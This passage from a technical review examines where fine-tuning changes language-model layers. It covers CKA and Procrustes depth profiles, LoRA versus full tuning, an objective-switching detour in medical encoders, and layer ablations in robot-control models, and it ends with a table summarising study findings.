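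Billa's totals also count one borderline result, Pythia-160m's slope of 0.018 on a task with masked spans, as surviving for language-modelling objectives (seven of eight survive) but not for parallel blocks (two of eight).

### What the control can show

The equal-step control is less decisive than it looks because AdamW, the optimiser in all these runs, already cancels much of the difference in gradient size between layers. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical magnitude, so multiplying all of a layer's gradients by ten hardly changes that layer's steps. The control probably evens out other differences between layers, such as the starting size of their weights and how consistently their gradients point the same way.

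It also changes the models much more. Billa chose *τ* to produce about as much overall change as standard training, but in Pythia-160m the distance at 40% depth rose from 0.088 to 0.956 on the next-token objective. Even if every step pointed in a random direction, 15,625 steps of 0.1% each would move the weights about 12% from their starting values.

A slope of zero can also hide large differences between layers. Pythia-160m's distances under the control rise from 0.373 at 10% depth to 0.956 at 40%, then fall to 0.479 at the last layer, yet the straight line fitted to them is level. A positive slope is equally hard to interpret, because changes in lower layers carry over into the hidden states above them.

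The control is therefore good evidence that a depth profile depends on how the model is trained, but much weaker evidence about which part of the profile comes from the model itself.

Under standard training, the pattern is fairly stable across model sizes. On the next-token objective, OPT's slope stays between 0.179 and 0.219 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and Pythia's between 0.131 and 0.174 up to 6.9 billion. Billa used LoRA to save memory on models with 2.7 billion parameters or more, so comparing sizes also partly compares training methods.

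### Does one large token inflate the last layer's share?

Billa also calculated how much of the total change in CKA falls at the last of the seven depths. The share is 41% for BERT-base, 47% for Pythia-160m, 56% for CodeGen, 57% for RWKV, 69% for Mamba, 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for OPT-125m. Billa attributes the gap between the decoders to their blocks. I suspect massive activations account for part of it.

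Averaging over tokens and centring the data removes the effect of a huge first token only if all the inputs have the same length. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and the others have a norm of 1. The first token contributes a vector of norm 100 to the average in a text of 10 tokens, but only 50 in a text of 20. The other tokens together contribute at most 1. Even after centring, most of the variation between the averages reflects text length, which fine-tuning can't change, so CKA stays near 1 until the first token's norm shrinks near the output.

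Billa's figures for OPT-125m fit this explanation. If a change is spread evenly over many directions, Procrustes distance and CKA should both reflect it, as they do in BERT-base, where a distance of 0.205 at 75% depth accompanies a CKA change of 0.035. In OPT-125m under the control, a larger distance of 0.257 at 90% depth accompanies a CKA change of only 0.001. Both numbers would result if 97% of the squared length lay along one direction that training left unchanged and the other 3% had changed completely. At OPT's last layer, both measures again reflect the change, with a distance of 0.378 and a CKA change of 0.114.

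BERT normalises after each addition, which prevents any token's vector from growing a thousand times longer than the rest, and its last-layer share is among the lowest. But Pythia-160m also has massive activations, and its share is less than half of OPT's, so massive activations can't be the whole explanation. Recomputing the shares without the first token, or with only the last token of each text, would show how much of the gap remains.

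The rise towards the output is most reliable in the encoders. In OPT and GPT-2, the same problem may cause part of the rise, because the Procrustes distance is also relative to the total size of the hidden states.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Billa's runs also show that LoRA can change the shape of the profile. The table compares rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, using the Procrustes distance at four depths.

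| Model and objective | Method | 10% | 40% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | All weights | 0.088 | 0.135 | 0.223 | 0.344 |
| | LoRA | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.167 | 0.308 |
| Pythia-160m, next token | All weights | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.157 | 0.285 |
| | LoRA | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.203 |
| Pythia-160m, SimCSE | All weights | 0.245 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 0.632 |
| | LoRA | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.478 |

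LoRA reduced the drift in every layer, but much more in the early and middle layers than at the output. In the SimCSE runs, full fine-tuning changed Pythia's middle layers most, while LoRA barely changed them. Both methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, so some of the difference may be because the LoRA runs learned less.

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, made a similar comparison on models that process sequences of amino acids instead of words. They fine-tuned 14 models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on six tasks, such as predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, with three seeds each. They tuned each model both fully and with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with weights stored at 4 bits.

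CKA between the two versions was usually close to 1 in the early layers and lower in the middle and late ones. QLoRA changed roughly the same layers of the untuned model as full fine-tuning did, but changed them less. Ankh Base was an exception, since its two versions differed in the early and middle layers and became more similar in the final ones.

The gap between full fine-tuning and QLoRA did not change steadily with model size, even within one family. It was much larger in the middle-to-late layers of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters than in those of ESM-2 with 3 billion. The layer profile of the largest ESM-2 tested also depended more on the task. After training on solubility, its fully fine-tuned and QLoRA versions were almost identical at every layer, but on two other tasks they diverged in the early layers. The larger models often needed a learning rate ten times lower for full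 fine-tuning than for QLoRA, so the size of these gaps is hard to attribute to LoRA itself.

Both studies used rank 8 for these comparisons, so they can't show how drift depends on LoRA's rank.

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) argue in *SliceFine* that it hardly matters which part of a weight matrix is trained. They divided the matrices of RoBERTa-base into slices, or groups of neighbouring rows or columns, and found that the slices had almost the same spread of eigenvalues. From this they conclude that training any slice that is wide enough lowers the loss. This is a weak claim, because nearly every weight in a trained network has some gradient on a new task, and a small enough step down any non-zero gradient lowers the loss.

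They also report that training a few slices spread across the layers can match full fine-tuning, often with slices only one row or column wide, if the training moves to a new position about every 500 steps. They expect unfamiliar kinds of data to need wider slices, because the useful variation there spreads over more directions. The slices cover many layers, so this result doesn't compare depths. But if many different sets of weights can learn the same task, where a model changed may depend more on which weights were free to move than on where the task had to be learned.

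Billa tested placing LoRA adapters only in the layers that had changed most. On BERT-base's masked-word objective, this gave a loss of 2.440, worse than placing them in randomly chosen layers (2.305) or using a thinner adapter in every layer (2.257). On Mamba, adapters in the high-change layers did better than adapters in random layers in five of six comparisons, but adapters in all layers still did better.

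### Changing the objective partway

Continued pre-training on medical text is a clear case in which training does not matter mainly near the output. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained ModernBERT encoders to predict the next token, as a decoder does, then returned to the usual masked-word training for a tenth as many tokens. The control models had the same data and amount of training but predicted masked words throughout.

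The detour raised the average score of a 22-layer French model on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. To find out where the two models differed, Touchent and de la Clergerie compared them by CKA at every layer and divided the result by the difference between two control models with different random seeds:

$$r_l = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}(\text{detour}_l,\ \text{control}_l)}{1 - \text{CKA}(\text{control}'_l,\ \text{control}_l)}$$

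In layers 0 to 7, the detour made 5 to 44 times as much difference as a change of seed. In the deeper layers, the detour also made a large difference, but so did a change of seed, and the ratio was close to 1. A study without the second seed could easily have placed the detour's effect near the output.

The ratio favours the early layers. CKA can't fall below 0, so a ratio of 5 is possible only where the seeds differ by less than 0.2. In layers where the seeds differ by 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2, whatever the detour's effect.

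Freezing layers gives better evidence. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the detour, the score fell to 59.3, close to the control. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead left it at 61.2. The early layers therefore had to change for the model to benefit, but most of the middle ones did not. The top layers were never frozen, so they may also have had to change.

The benefit couldn't be transferred afterwards by copying layers. On one task, the control model scored 31.9 with layers 0 to 7 copied from the detour model, compared with 32.8 without them and 39.9 for the detour model. The copied layers no longer matched the layers above them. Similarly, tuned upper layers worked less well on a base model's lower layers in Zhou's experiments.

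These encoders had 150 and 350 million parameters. Touchent and de la Clergerie also tried the reverse detour on a decoder, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters. It left a difference of 26% by the same measure, compared with 57% and 67% in the encoders. But the decoder came from another model family, so the comparison doesn't establish that the direction of attention caused the gap.

### When the output is a movement

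Causal results can depend on how a model produces its output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies models that take camera images, and usually a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. Most of these models start from a language model. Success is easy to score because the robot either completes the task or doesn't.

Setting any one layer of X-VLA, or any one movement-generating layer of GR00T N1.5, to zero reduced success to 0%. In SmolVLA, removing one movement-generating layer reduced average success on one set of tasks only from 74.8% to 71.0%, though on the longest tasks it fell from 41.2% to 19.2%. This test can't identify a bottleneck in a model where every layer is indispensable.

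The models ranked differently under a gentler intervention, in which Grant and colleagues removed single sparse-autoencoder features and counted how often the success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points. At most depths in the movement-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, it fell that far in at least 40% of the combinations of feature and task. In X-VLA, it did so in fewer than 10% of combinations at almost every layer, although removing any whole layer made the model fail.

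The closest thing to a test of the output format is a comparison between OpenVLA, which writes movements as discrete tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers. When Grant and colleagues replaced hidden states with an autoencoder's approximation, OpenVLA failed completely at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 80% of the time when the autoencoder handled each token separately. Their explanation is that a small error can push a discrete movement into the wrong category but only slightly shifts a continuous one.

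That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because the two versions also had different fine-tuning. It still raises a problem for text models, because a patch that barely changes the scores can change which token ranks first. A depth profile based on right and wrong answers may therefore change abruptly where one based on log-probabilities changes gradually.

### Mixtures of experts, reasoning models and size

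Nearly all the models so far are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Results on such models are scattered. Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation was more than 200 times smaller in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, than in the dense Qwen3-32B. The two models come from different generations, so the experts may not be the reason for the difference. If no token's vector in the mixture-of-experts model is much longer than the rest, the model may not have a compression valley.

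The main evidence on reasoning training comes from one model, Tülu 3.1, whose last-layer effective rank fell during reinforcement learning. The compression valley appears in models of up to 120 billion parameters, but the comparisons of base and tuned models in the table below only go up to 32 billion.

The last column shows only how widely each result holds. A pattern that recurs in many models can still be just a correlation.

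| Study and claim | Models tested | Largest size | Training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues: a huge BOS token causes the entropy valley | 6 decoders | 8B (120B on one problem) | Pre-training | Holds across five families |
| Chen and colleagues: massive activations survive tuning | Qwen2.5, 3 sizes | 32B | Instruction tuning | Holds at all sizes of one family |
| Skean and colleagues: a middle layer gives better embeddings than the last | Decoders, BERT, Mamba | 8B | Mostly pre-training | Holds across architectures |
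| Odonnat and colleagues: probes do better around 60% depth than at the end | 9 models, 3 families | 12B | None (frozen models) | Holds, but the best depth varies by family |
| Chang and colleagues: information peaks before the last layer | 4 decoders | 8B | SFT | Depends on task and number of layers |
| Phang and colleagues: tuned layers form two blocks | 3 encoders | 24 layers | SFT | Clear in two of three |
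| Liu and colleagues: breaks in similarity mark the layers that tuning relies on | 5 chat models | 13B | Further SFT | Uncertain, as the breaks depend on the method |
| Zhou: late changes depend on early ones | 5 model pairs | 32B | Instruction tuning | Holds in all five, but not in a model tuned for mathematics |
| Chaudhury: preference tuning acts through a middle layer | Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | All post-training | Not established even there |
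| Li, Sen and colleagues: hidden states change most near the output | 4 decoders | 7B | SFT | Holds in all four |
| Churina and colleagues: late layers carry learned falsehoods | Qwen2.5, 2 sizes | 3B | Continued pre-training | Differs between sizes |
| Merchant and colleagues: tuning mainly changes the top layers | BERT | 12 layers | SFT | Depends on the task |
| Durrani and colleagues: linguistic information gets harder to read in upper layers | 3 encoders | 12 layers | SFT | Much weaker in BERT |
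| Zhao and colleagues: middle layers are the best place to train | OLMo2, 4 sizes | 32B | SFT with LoRA | Best layers differ at every size |
| Harada and colleagues: weight changes at 60% depth go with better scores | 12 base models | About 7B | SFT | Holds across models of one size |
| Sinha and colleagues: preference methods differ in how readable they make preferences | 3 models | 4B | 6 preference methods | KTO and GRPO consistent, DPO and ORPO not |
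| Lee, Bai and colleagues: DPO spreads a small change over many layers | GPT-2 Medium | 24 layers | DPO | One model and one behaviour |
| Du and colleagues: facts stay at the same depth | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | All post-training | Holds on seven datasets |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues: effective rank rises with DPO and falls with reinforcement learning | Tülu 3.1 | 8B | Every stage | One model |
| Billa: change rises towards the output | 15 models, 4 architectures | 6.9B | Pre-training-style and contrastive objectives | Holds under ordinary training, but no instruction or preference tuning, one author and one corpus |
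| Zeisler and colleagues: QLoRA and full tuning agree in early layers | 14 protein models | 3B | SFT | Holds in most, with no trend by size |
| Touchent and de la Clergerie: a change of objective acts through early layers | Encoders, 2 sizes | 350M | Continued pre-training | Similarity results hold at both sizes, freezing tested at one |
| Grant and colleagues: sensitivity to damage varies with architecture | 6 robot models | 7B | Robot demonstrations | No common depth profile |
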